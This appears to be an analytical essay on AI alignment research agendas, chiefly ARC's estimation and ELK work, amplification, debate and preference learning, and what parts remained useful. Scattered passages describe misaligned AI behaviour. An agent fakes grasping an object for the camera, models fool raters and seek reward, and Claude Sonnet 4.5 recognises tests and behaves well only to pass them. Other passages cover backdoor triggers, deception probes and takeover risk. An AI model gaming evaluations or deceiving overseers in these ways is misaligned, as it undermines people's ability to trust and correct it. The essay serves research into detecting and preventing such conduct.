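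Soares wrote his criticism as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. He said he had worked on the problem for a few years and failed. He also called the problem "normally hard" and blamed the poor outlook on how few people were trying to solve it.

### What the researchers replied

Christiano thought the argument was too vague to guide research. He listed four ways a model could gain abilities outside ordinary training:

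- It might search internally for policies that work well.
- Patterns of thought might compete inside it, with the most powerful ones taking over.
- It might deliberately work out how to think better.
- It might build new algorithms that carry risks of their own.

In the first case, training would have to favour models that keep their internal search aligned, and an aligned search would have to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano accepted that some of these were real problems but saw no reason to think any of them was fatal. He added that existing proposals fail in more basic ways, so nobody had inferred the sharp left turn from a pattern of failures.

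John Wentworth, whose research Soares had praised for attacking the real problem, objected that stating the problem clearly might be the hardest part, so researchers who work only on difficulties they can already describe might never reach it. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, not a formal definition. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known kind of attack without assuming it is the only kind. Wentworth largely accepted this.

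Others said that Soares had judged their work by an aim they didn't have. A member of ARC explained that ELK was an ingredient of outer alignment. In this member's view, AI trained on today's tasks would become catastrophic as it grew more powerful, even without a sudden jump in its abilities, so the problem ELK addresses needs solving either way. The person who wrote most of the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI said much the same, and had never thought training for truthfulness would solve the central problems by itself.

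Shah agreed that the plans he favoured didn't deal with a sharp left turn, and said this was mostly because he didn't expect one. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the dialogues, gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%. Quintin Pope questioned the evidence for it, arguing that how a person's values develop over a lifetime is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. He reasoned that humanity evolved only once while billions of people have grown up, and that someone who loves dogs probably wouldn't wipe them out after becoming powerful. He gave human learning about 66% of the weight in his thinking and evolution about 4%.

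This disagreement predated Soares's post. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that Soares's institute thought Christiano's work on outer alignment obscured the core difficulties. Christiano wasn't yet convinced that a deep core existed. He thought that if people tried, they could probably breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans but still friendly and docile.

The replies mostly concede that the plans leave out the sharp left turn, so the main question is how likely that turn is. If a plan would fail in a sharp left turn, its chance of success has to be multiplied by the chance that none happens. Somebody who shared Ngo's 20% estimate of a turn would cut the plan's chance of success by a fifth, and somebody who was 90% sure of one would cut it by nine-tenths. Soares's argument doesn't show that any particular component is false. The argument also may not be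 settled soon, because Soares didn't expect much more evidence before the turn itself.

### Staff, money and the rise of language models

Proposals can also lose attention for reasons unrelated to whether they would work. Thomas and Eli counted three researchers at ARC and ten employees at Ought in 2022. In groups that small, one or two departures can make an approach look abandoned.

Poor communication can have the same effect. Gavin found no public output from ARC's theoretical work in 2023. Matolcsi, who joined that October, volunteered to write about ARC's plans but kept putting it off because he never felt he understood Christiano's thinking well enough. He now believes this is a large part of why ARC published so little about its agenda. An outsider could easily have taken the lack of publications as a sign of failure.

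Meanwhile, most of the staff and money went into methods for the language models that companies were already selling. Gavin guessed that about a thousand people were working on methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. He also thought the big companies were relying heavily on scalable oversight, the broad field that includes amplification and debate. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that planned to automate alignment research, partly with related methods. So some of the attention the older plans lost went to closely related methods.

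None of this is evidence against the plans. Popularity isn't evidence for a method either, and one reader of Soares's post worried that alignment researchers had become committed to believing their work was tractable because their salaries and standing depended on it.

Changes in AI itself are different, because they can affect whether a condition that a plan needs is met. The theory of assistance games doesn't explain how to get a neural network to pursue the person's reward, which Thomas called "the hard part". He thought there was about a 95% chance that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would lead to AGI. Eli put the chance above 80%, and understood that Russell and others mainly expected assistance games to help if deep learning didn't lead to AGI. The success of deep learning was therefore a good reason to lower confidence in assistance games as a complete plan,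 although it didn't affect the mathematics.

This change is less of a problem for amplification, because Christiano designed it for machine learning from the start. Looking back, he thinks an essay from 2016 described the AI of 2026 quite well, but he regrets giving too little weight to scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work. He wrote two of the three proposals, so this shift in his priorities probably explains some of their lost credibility. But the shift wasn't a response to anyone showing that either proposal was impossible.

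### Unfinished work and common difficulties

Defenders can fairly complain that critics judged research directions as if they were finished plans. In his reply to Soares, Christiano said he tries to find the hardest difficulty he can state concretely and make progress on it, without expecting any one solution to cover everything. Someone who works this way treats an open problem as the next task. Christiano also told AI Impacts that many technical problems feel intractable and then get solved after ten years of effort.

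Assistance games have now had those ten years, and amplification has had eight. Neither has a reliable way to make a trained model pursue the intended goal in new situations. Few people worked on either, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for a large field, but it should still count as evidence. The defence also applies only to the proposals' own claims. Anyone who wanted to use one of them to align a real system would need a finished version with no gaps.

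The other defence, which Christiano used against Yudkowsky in 2018, is that a difficulty shared by every approach is no reason to prefer a different one. This is right as a guide to choosing research. A critic who recommends a rival has to show that it avoids the difficulty or handles it better.

But a company or government deciding whether to build a very capable system needs to know how likely at least one of the methods is to work. In the earlier example with three proposals, halving the chance that the shared condition holds doesn't change which proposal looks best, but it cuts the chance that at least one works from 24% to 12%.

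## Which parts kept their value without the plan?

Someone who gives every full-solution proposal a low chance of working may still want to use pieces of them. A component is separable if it meets three conditions:

- It has its own measure of success, so people can tell whether it works before anyone finishes the rest of the plan.
- It uses inputs that exist now, such as today's models, code or human ratings.
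- It helps someone who rejects the plan.

A model that finds bugs in code is useful even without debate, the alignment plan it was meant to serve. Researchers can count the bugs it finds, there is plenty of code to try it on, and software companies want fewer bugs whether or not they use debate for alignment. Informed oversight, as Christiano defined it, can't be measured independently, because researchers would have to know everything a model knows about its own action, which is what they are trying to find out.

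Some researchers now choose their work by a similar standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and now works on problems it can attack directly, measuring its progress with experiments.

The test is about usefulness, not safety, and its verdict can change as a method improves.

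### Learning from human preferences

Amplification and debate both have to train a model on judgements that are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, so the person judges only a small sample of what the agent does.

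The reward model gives each clip a total score, r. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then roughly

P(A preferred) = e^(rA) / (e^(rA) + e^(rB))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

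Christiano has said that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems with it. He wanted to remove that objection and then use the same methods to build amplification.

Preference learning is now a standard stage in training chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

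Amplification's idea of an overseer that grows stronger with the model kept its value without the rest of the plan. Each round of amplification gives the person overseeing the model better helpers. An ordinary rater has no such help and can reward only what looks good. One of OpenAI's early agents, whose task was to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The ELK report describes the same problem on a larger scale, with a diamond that may only look safe on camera, and preference learning alone does not solve it.

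### Models that criticise answers

William Saunders, who won part of Christiano's prize in 2018, later worked on critique models at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), he, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But the models could also recognise some bad answers whose flaws they could not or did not explain, so a critique may not reflect everything the model can detect.

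*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to code. People inserted bugs into programs, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. A model called CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human contractors did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than the models alone.

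Companies now use such tools every day. OpenAI built an automatic code reviewer because AI writes code faster than people can check it, and nobody can assume that the code is correct or that the model writing it is trustworthy (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer examines every change OpenAI's developers propose to internal code, and that more than 80% of the developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer works much better when it has access to the whole codebase and not only the changed lines.

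A positive reaction shows that a developer liked a comment, not how many serious bugs the reviewer missed. The same model also writes the code, so writer and reviewer may share blind spots. Trębacz warned that developers might rely too much on the reviewer and that models might learn to game its checks.

Critics also work without a human reader. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, describes a critic that scores an agent's work while it is still in progress. A low score can stop the run or make the agent try again before a broken attempt reaches a human reviewer.

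None of these tools depends on the theory of debate. They use a single critique, without the long contest in which two equal opponents narrow a dispute to something a judge can check. This fits Elasky's finding that replies after the first critique made no measurable difference. But the contest was the reason to expect honesty to win when the judge is much weaker than the models, so a code reviewer's success is little evidence that honesty would win in that case.

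### Do reasoning models descend from amplification?

Developers now routinely let a model reason at length, train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described such a cycle in *STaR* (2022). DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 by rewarding correct answers, then used about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, to train smaller models. This looks a lot like amplification followed by distillation, because a slow process produces good answers and a faster model learns to reproduce them.

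The resemblance is real, but amplification is more closely related to expert iteration, a method for playing board games that Anthony, Tian and Barber described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training is an example. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei acknowledged the connection in their 2018 paper, and wrote that amplification differs because it uses no external reward function.

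Reasoning models are usually trained on tasks with results that can be checked automatically. A mathematics problem has an answer and a program either passes its tests or doesn't, just as the rules of Go decide who won. This training doesn't require a person to split up the question or a trusted overseer to judge the steps. Both families of ideas existed by 2017, and developers could have arrived at today's training methods without reading about amplification.

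*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to amplification. A model criticises its own answer against a written principle, revises the answer, and then trains on the revision. The critique and revision supply the training signal, so no answer key is needed. But one model does all the work, and no one has to show that the combined system is more trustworthy than its student. The inductive argument for safety, which was the point of amplification, doesn't carry over to either method.

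### A stated reward as evidence

Some of the inventors of assistance games applied their approach to a smaller problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that a designer has written a reward function that works well in the training environment, but might not work elsewhere. The robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted:

P(true reward | stated reward, training environment) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward)

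The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is high when following the stated reward in training would have produced behaviour that also scores highly under the true reward.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The designer has thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava, which appears on none of the training maps. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk straight through lava. A robot using inverse reward design accounts for the possibility that the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous. If the robot would lose 100 points by crossing harmful lava and 5 by taking a detour, even a 6% chance that lava is harmful makes the detour worthwhile.

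Inverse reward design keeps its value without the plan. Researchers can count how often a robot enters the lava, designers already write reward functions, and anyone who builds robots might want protection against mistakes in them. The off-switch result, by contrast, helps only if a machine's situation really matches the game it describes. But the users of inverse reward design are mostly researchers in robotics and reward learning, and it is used far less widely than preference learning. One reason is the amount of computation it needs. To judge how likely a designer was to write a particular reward, the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under many other rewards, which means solving a planning problem for each one.

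The method leaves out the continuing interaction between person and robot. The robot reads the stated reward once and then acts cautiously. It doesn't watch the person, ask questions or plan on being taught.

### Probes for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's knowledge of what is true without telling it any correct answers. They gave the model pairs of statements, such as the same question followed by "yes" and by "no", and recorded its internal activity for each. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each record into a probability of truth, p. It had to minimise

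[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and a pair of 0.9 and 0.9 gives 1.45.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, even though it used no labels. It stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly. Researchers could run it on existing models while ARC was still looking for a worst-case solution.

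The weakness is that many features other than truth also take opposite values on a statement and its negation. A human simulator's answers do this, since a person who believes the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it is gone. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the probe's training objective. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each example, the probe often learned to detect which word was present. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn to report that opinion. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by Levinstein and Herrmann, found that probes could fail even on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

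Later work has gone in two directions, one of which keeps the idea of working without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of answers in which the model can predict each one from the rest, then train the model on those answers. This matched training on correct labels in several tests, but it can't draw out a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. If what people would believe is more prominent than what is true, nothing in the method favors the truth.

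Other researchers use labelled examples and don't try to detect truth in general. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive instructions. In their tests, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, but they still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes for detecting misuse were running in the company's public products. Those probes detect dangerous requests, and people can label examples of these. They don't address the hard part of ELK, which is getting a truthful answer when nobody can supply the label.

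### Rare outputs and hidden triggers

The problem of estimating how often a model will produce a rare output clearly kept its value without the plan. Researchers can choose outputs rare enough to be difficult but common enough to measure by brute force, then compare each method's estimate with the real rate. When Gabe Wu and Hilton did this, importance sampling beat the methods that came from ARC's own theory. Someone who rejects the theory can therefore still work on the problem and use the best current method.

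In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) work on a similar question. They use a small set of test prompts to predict the worst behaviour a model will show when it receives far more prompts after release. This helps a company decide whether its testing was thorough enough, provided the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. No method of this kind provides the estimate ARC wanted, which would hold even if a model misbehaved only in response to a signal that no tester could think of.

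ARC also studied such signals directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and behaves as before on almost all other inputs. A defender receives the altered function and an input, and must tell whether the input is the trigger.

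Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are. If a rule separates two classes with a single straight line, an attacker can't change its answer for one point without changing it for many neighbours, which lets the defender detect the attack. The paper proves that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples, it is also efficiently defendable. But for programs in general, under assumptions many cryptographers accept, an attacker can scramble the code so that no efficient defender can find the trigger.

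The theorems are useful to anyone who studies tampering with machine learning models, because they show where a general-purpose detector is impossible. ARC used the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which training corresponds to the attacker and evidence that training is over corresponds to the trigger. The theorems don't depend on that analogy, but they don't establish it either, because the attacker's strategy in the game has to work for a random trigger and real training has no such requirement.

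### How ARC's estimator works

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made outperforming sampling its main technical goal, partly because this was more concrete than its earlier goals and closer to useful applications. The first big result came in May 2026, for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of layered network. The task is to find one particular network's average output over random inputs, given its weights. Sampling would run many inputs through the network and average the results, whereas ARC's method estimates the average from the weights without running any inputs.

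It works out how the values in each layer are distributed, then uses that description to work out the distribution in the next layer. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. If the inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The network then replaces negative values with zero. An exact formula for the effect of this step on a normal distribution gives a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 8.5.

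Suppose a second neuron multiplies the same inputs by 4 and −3. Its output has the same mean and variance as the first neuron's and is independent of it. If a neuron in the next layer takes the first output minus half of the second, its sum has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 10.7. This sum is no longer exactly normal. Treating it as normal, and again replacing negative values with zero, gives an average of 1.86. The true average is 1.61, so the estimate is about 15% too high.

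This error is usually smaller in a wide network, where each sum combines hundreds of terms and so comes much closer to a normal distribution. The method can reduce the error further by tracking more of the statistics called cumulants. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from it, for example by leaning to one side. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

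ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version of its method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The advantage therefore grows with width. It shrinks with depth because each layer adds to the errors of the layers before it. The table gives results for networks 256 neurons wide.

| Hidden layers | ARC's best versions compared with sampling |
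|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 for the same computation |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

ARC's method does particularly well on rare events. With N samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event whose probability is below 1/N. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, ARC's method was typically within 30% of the right answer for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

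The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already described the basic idea in 2022, and other researchers had been passing means and variances through networks since at least 1999. ARC had no measure of success for this component in 2022, but by 2026 it had one: beating sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC credits that goal with leading it to the details that made the method accurate. Without two of those details, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

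So far, mostly mathematicians and computer scientists can use the estimator. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) extends the approach to problems outside neural networks, such as estimating how many ways there are to satisfy a random logical formula. Among neural networks, the estimator works for those with random weights, which nobody deploys. Training makes particular high-order cumulants important, and the method has no way to identify which ones to follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. Researchers have still not explained the trained models in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters each.

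ARC used the estimator to train one small network to copy another, without showing it any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### A public contest

A contest shows whether a problem makes sense to people with no stake in the plan. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, invited anyone to improve on the estimator. AIcrowd ranks entries by accuracy within a fixed limit on computation and tests the finalists on networks they haven't seen. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid it.

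Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This change is a reasonable way to get better ideas for such methods, but success in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence that the methods work in general.

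*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that in one contestant's tests, a version of ARC's method that tracks third-order cumulants was 46 times better than sampling at 4 layers but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at 32, so it was not a good replacement for sampling at that depth. Several teams used the calculation to improve sampling instead. One predicted the average activity at layer 6 and compared it with the average in its sample. The team used the difference, which measured how unrepresentative the sample was, to correct the final answer, and this cut the error by a factor of about 2.4 on new networks.

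### What had no use outside the plan

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always match sampling, but the term "mechanistic" is undefined. In 2026 ARC tried to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. If that were true, researchers might be able to set aside the undefined term and search for any estimator that beats sampling, which is a precise goal that AI systems can work on.

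The conjecture is about the sum of an estimator's squared errors at budgets of one sample, two samples, three and so on. Sampling's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but slowly, reaching about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion. An estimator whose error shrinks slightly faster can have a finite total.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) announced a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found and ARC had verified in Lean, a program for checking proofs. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle survives, and so do several estimators that ARC found along the way.

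The conjecture had a clear measure of success and needed no future technology, but it helped only people who wanted a formal substitute for ARC's idea of "mechanistic". Even if true, it might not have helped them much, because some refined forms of sampling also achieve a finite total and aren't mechanistic. The work took about a person-year, and ARC now calls it a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem.

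Mechanistic anomaly detection was once the centre of ARC's plan for ELK. It fails earlier because nobody has yet stated it precisely, as Winer of ARC acknowledges. Outsiders can borrow the idea of looking for unusual internal activity, but they have to define their own measure of success.

### Survivors are easier to notice

A list of useful components makes full-solution proposals look more productive than they were, because people in AI widely remember successes like preference learning and mostly forget conjectures that lasted six months. The contest was biased in the other direction, because its scoring prizes gave leading teams a reason to keep quiet. The teams at the very top of the Phase 1 leaderboard published nothing, so the census has no record of their methods.

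A fairer comparison starts from a plan's own list of parts. Of the five ingredients Winer lists for ARC's plan, only the estimators have produced a method outsiders can run. Amplification has done better. Decomposition led to book summaries and a research assistant, critique models are a modest counterpart to informed oversight, and work on reliability produced practical adversarial training. In each case, the surviving method does an easier job than the plan required. Work on corrigibility has produced much argument but no tool in comparable use.

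Some of the surviving parts would also have appeared without the plans. Researchers had trained agents on human comparisons before 2017, and Christiano himself thinks somebody would eventually have applied preference learning to language models. Software companies also have good reason to build code reviewers. In such cases, the plan may only have made the method arrive earlier or led its inventors to look for weaknesses that a product team would have ignored. These cases show that parts can outlast a plan, but they are too selective a sample to show how often this happens.

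### Safer, or only more capable?

A more serious worry is that companies adopt a tool because it makes AI more useful, whether or not it makes AI safer. Preference learning, for example, helped turn language models into products, which attract investment that speeds up AI development.

Christiano defended his work on preference learning in early 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. He guessed that this work and his work on early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In return, he thought, researchers had learned to train models on human judgement, which more ambitious methods need, and could study realistic failures, such as models that fool their raters. He didn't claim that work on preference learning is always good for safety, and he wrote that researchers should have to show that each project deals with a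 real alignment failure.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), one reader objected that preference learning was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people had underestimated earlier models. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the reader's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

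Both figures rest mostly on judgement, and Christiano was assessing his own work. They also estimate the effect of a whole product, of which preference learning was one part. Another commenter supports the critic on one point, arguing that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently launched without this kind of training, behaved too badly to be commercially viable. If that is right, preference learning mattered more to the business than Christiano allowed.

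The safety benefit of preference learning is just as hard to settle. The training makes models more polite and more willing to follow instructions, but it also rewards them for looking good to a rater, so it may add to the reward-seeking that Christiano was warning about by 2026.

Preference learning and critique models are the most widely used of the surviving components, and they also improve products the most. The backdoor theorems and the random-network estimator do little for capability and have far fewer users. Misuse probes are a partial exception, since a company runs them to refuse some of its customers' requests. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much a component improves safety. A more informative test would compare two equally useful systems, one with the component and one without, to see which is less dangerous. For a code reviewer, that would mean planting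 sabotage by a capable model among ordinary bugs and counting how much of the sabotage the reviewer catches.

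## Is a whole plan still worth pursuing if it will probably fail?

A research plan with a 10% chance of success can be a better use of a team's time than one with a 60% chance, if its success would be worth enough more. A conjunctive proposal can therefore be worth working on even if it will probably fail. Most of the recent debate about this is over ARC's plan to explain what trained networks compute and use the explanations to train safer ones. People who have worked on the plan disagree about its value, and interpretability researchers elsewhere have had a similar dispute about their own most ambitious goal.

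### Christiano's case for a backup plan

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups: adjusting training so that models generalise well, stopping malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

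He expects methods within a group to fail together. For instance, adjusting training won't help if every version of it produces models that seek reward. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detection would still work, but developers might have no way to fix what they found.

People would then need a new method and would probably have months or years to find it. Christiano thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably delay uncontrollable AI by less than four years. He expects that period to be chaotic, with human attention scarce and AI systems still producing poor conceptual research. So he wants some people to work on a new method in advance, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

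Given ARC's roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't show the steps between these figures, but some invented numbers show how they could fit together:

- Existing methods break down in 25% of cases, and half of those cases end in takeover. This contributes 12.5 percentage points of risk.
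- One in ten of the other cases also ends in takeover, because developers apply workable methods badly. This adds 7.5 points, for a total of 20.
- Success at ARC would remove 10 of the 20 points. At a 10% chance of success, that is worth 1 point on average.
- Other people might have done the same work later, so ARC's work now gets credit for 40% of the benefit, or 0.4 points.

A reduction of 0.4 points is a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover, which would be remarkable for a small organisation. But the reduction is proportional to the chance of success. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the reduction would be 0.04 points, not counting the smaller ways Christiano thinks ARC might help.

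Christiano says one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that existing methods probably could work if developers pushed them much harder. Someone who helps developers do that might prevent more takeovers than someone working on a backup. A reader of the post objected that most alignment work consists of adjusting the tasks and rewards in training, and that no current method has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If that is right, 20–30% is too low and a backup is more valuable. Another reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how a model does something might also help people build more efficient AI, a drawback Christiano leaves out of his estimate.

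### What ARC could learn within a year

Christiano's hope that ARC would recognise failure within 6 to 12 months depends on its technical bet now being specific enough to be proved wrong. He says explaining the tiny trained networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection would be a huge milestone, and he is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Winer of ARC adds that finding good examples of structure in simple models of computation would be a big success, and that continuing to find none would be "a huge red flag". Setting a deadline for one of these tests would make slow progress harder to excuse.

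ARC may not have much longer than that. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November, that Christiano sees a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In that case ARC might have time to learn that its plan doesn't work but not to finish one that does. Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is compatible with a 70–80% chance that existing methods last until broadly superhuman AI, since superintelligence may be a higher bar and several methods together can do better than any one of them.

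### Hilton's intermediate goal

Replying to Matolcsi's criticism in 2025, Jacob Hilton defended ARC's research without relying on the full plan. He said the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, a formal theory of explanations developed well enough that people could convincingly apply it to neural networks. He thought such a theory would very likely be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's workings would be. Estimating rare failures and detecting anomalies would then be test cases that ARC could replace if they didn't work out.

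The theory could be valuable even if ARC never learned how to define a catastrophe. Christiano hopes for an explanation that would predict a chess-playing network's chance of winning. Such an explanation would have to include whatever makes the network's trying effective, so the predicted chance would fall in games where the network had stopped trying, even without an explicit statement that it had stopped.

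Matolcsi agreed that such a theory would be exciting, but argued that Hilton still needed to deal with empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack". He suspected that the same difficulty would arise even for a method that covered a range of networks trained on simple exact tasks. Explaining such networks one at a time might avoid it, but that didn't excite him much. He asked Hilton for an example of a goal that avoided the problem and would still have many uses.

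After discussing this with others, Hilton said that Matolcsi was basically right. Any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. They had found only one application that might avoid the problem, estimating rare failures when both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions, and they didn't find it especially compelling. Explaining even an exactly defined event might require facts about the world, and few dangers have exact definitions.

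Hilton still expected empirical regularities to be no harder than the theory, but he now favoured working on both in parallel to some extent. His intermediate goal therefore removes some of the plan's later steps but keeps two of its hardest. Under Christiano's 2026 rule, ARC must explain everything that follows from computation alone. This makes the goal easier to test, since a chess program needs no data from the outside world. But Christiano expects the explanation to be about as hard to find for a chess network as for a language model.

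### What a failed plan might leave behind

Matolcsi reports that when he worked at ARC, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, but he puts it at roughly zero. He admits that this may sound overconfident. Oddly, he says he doesn't go higher because so much is at stake that even a small probability would oblige him to return to ARC. That reasoning makes his exact figure less trustworthy, but it doesn't weaken his technical objections. He compares the plan to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the road in New York, while nobody knows what the middle will look like.

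He is more hopeful about by-products, and thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's work on its plan will produce a useful practical technique. Interpretability research has already produced one in sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. He asks people to judge ARC by its results, as they would judge other interpretability researchers. Most of those researchers have no specific plan for solving alignment, and he thinks it would be unfair to judge ARC more harshly for having one.

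It is sensible to judge a group's past work by the useful results it produced along the way, but the hope of such results is a weaker reason to choose the plan now. Matolcsi himself thinks it is a poor strategy to follow a plan that will almost certainly fail in the hope that something useful comes of it. He believes ARC's researchers would leave for other work if they shared his estimate of their plan's chance of success.

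### The case for near-term tests

Sparse autoencoders also show how hard it can be to recognise a useful by-product. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues write that they measured progress mainly by how accurately the features reconstructed a network's activity and how few features this took. They improved those scores without learning much about whether the method was useful. On practical tasks, it mostly did no better than simpler methods at recognising things in new kinds of data, and it did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. But it was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team decided that the method didn't justify so much effort.

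Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a goal that matters for advanced AI and then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to see signs of progress within two weeks and usually drops the idea if there are none.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers found a pattern in its internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little else about how the model worked, and the pattern that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting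 prompts.

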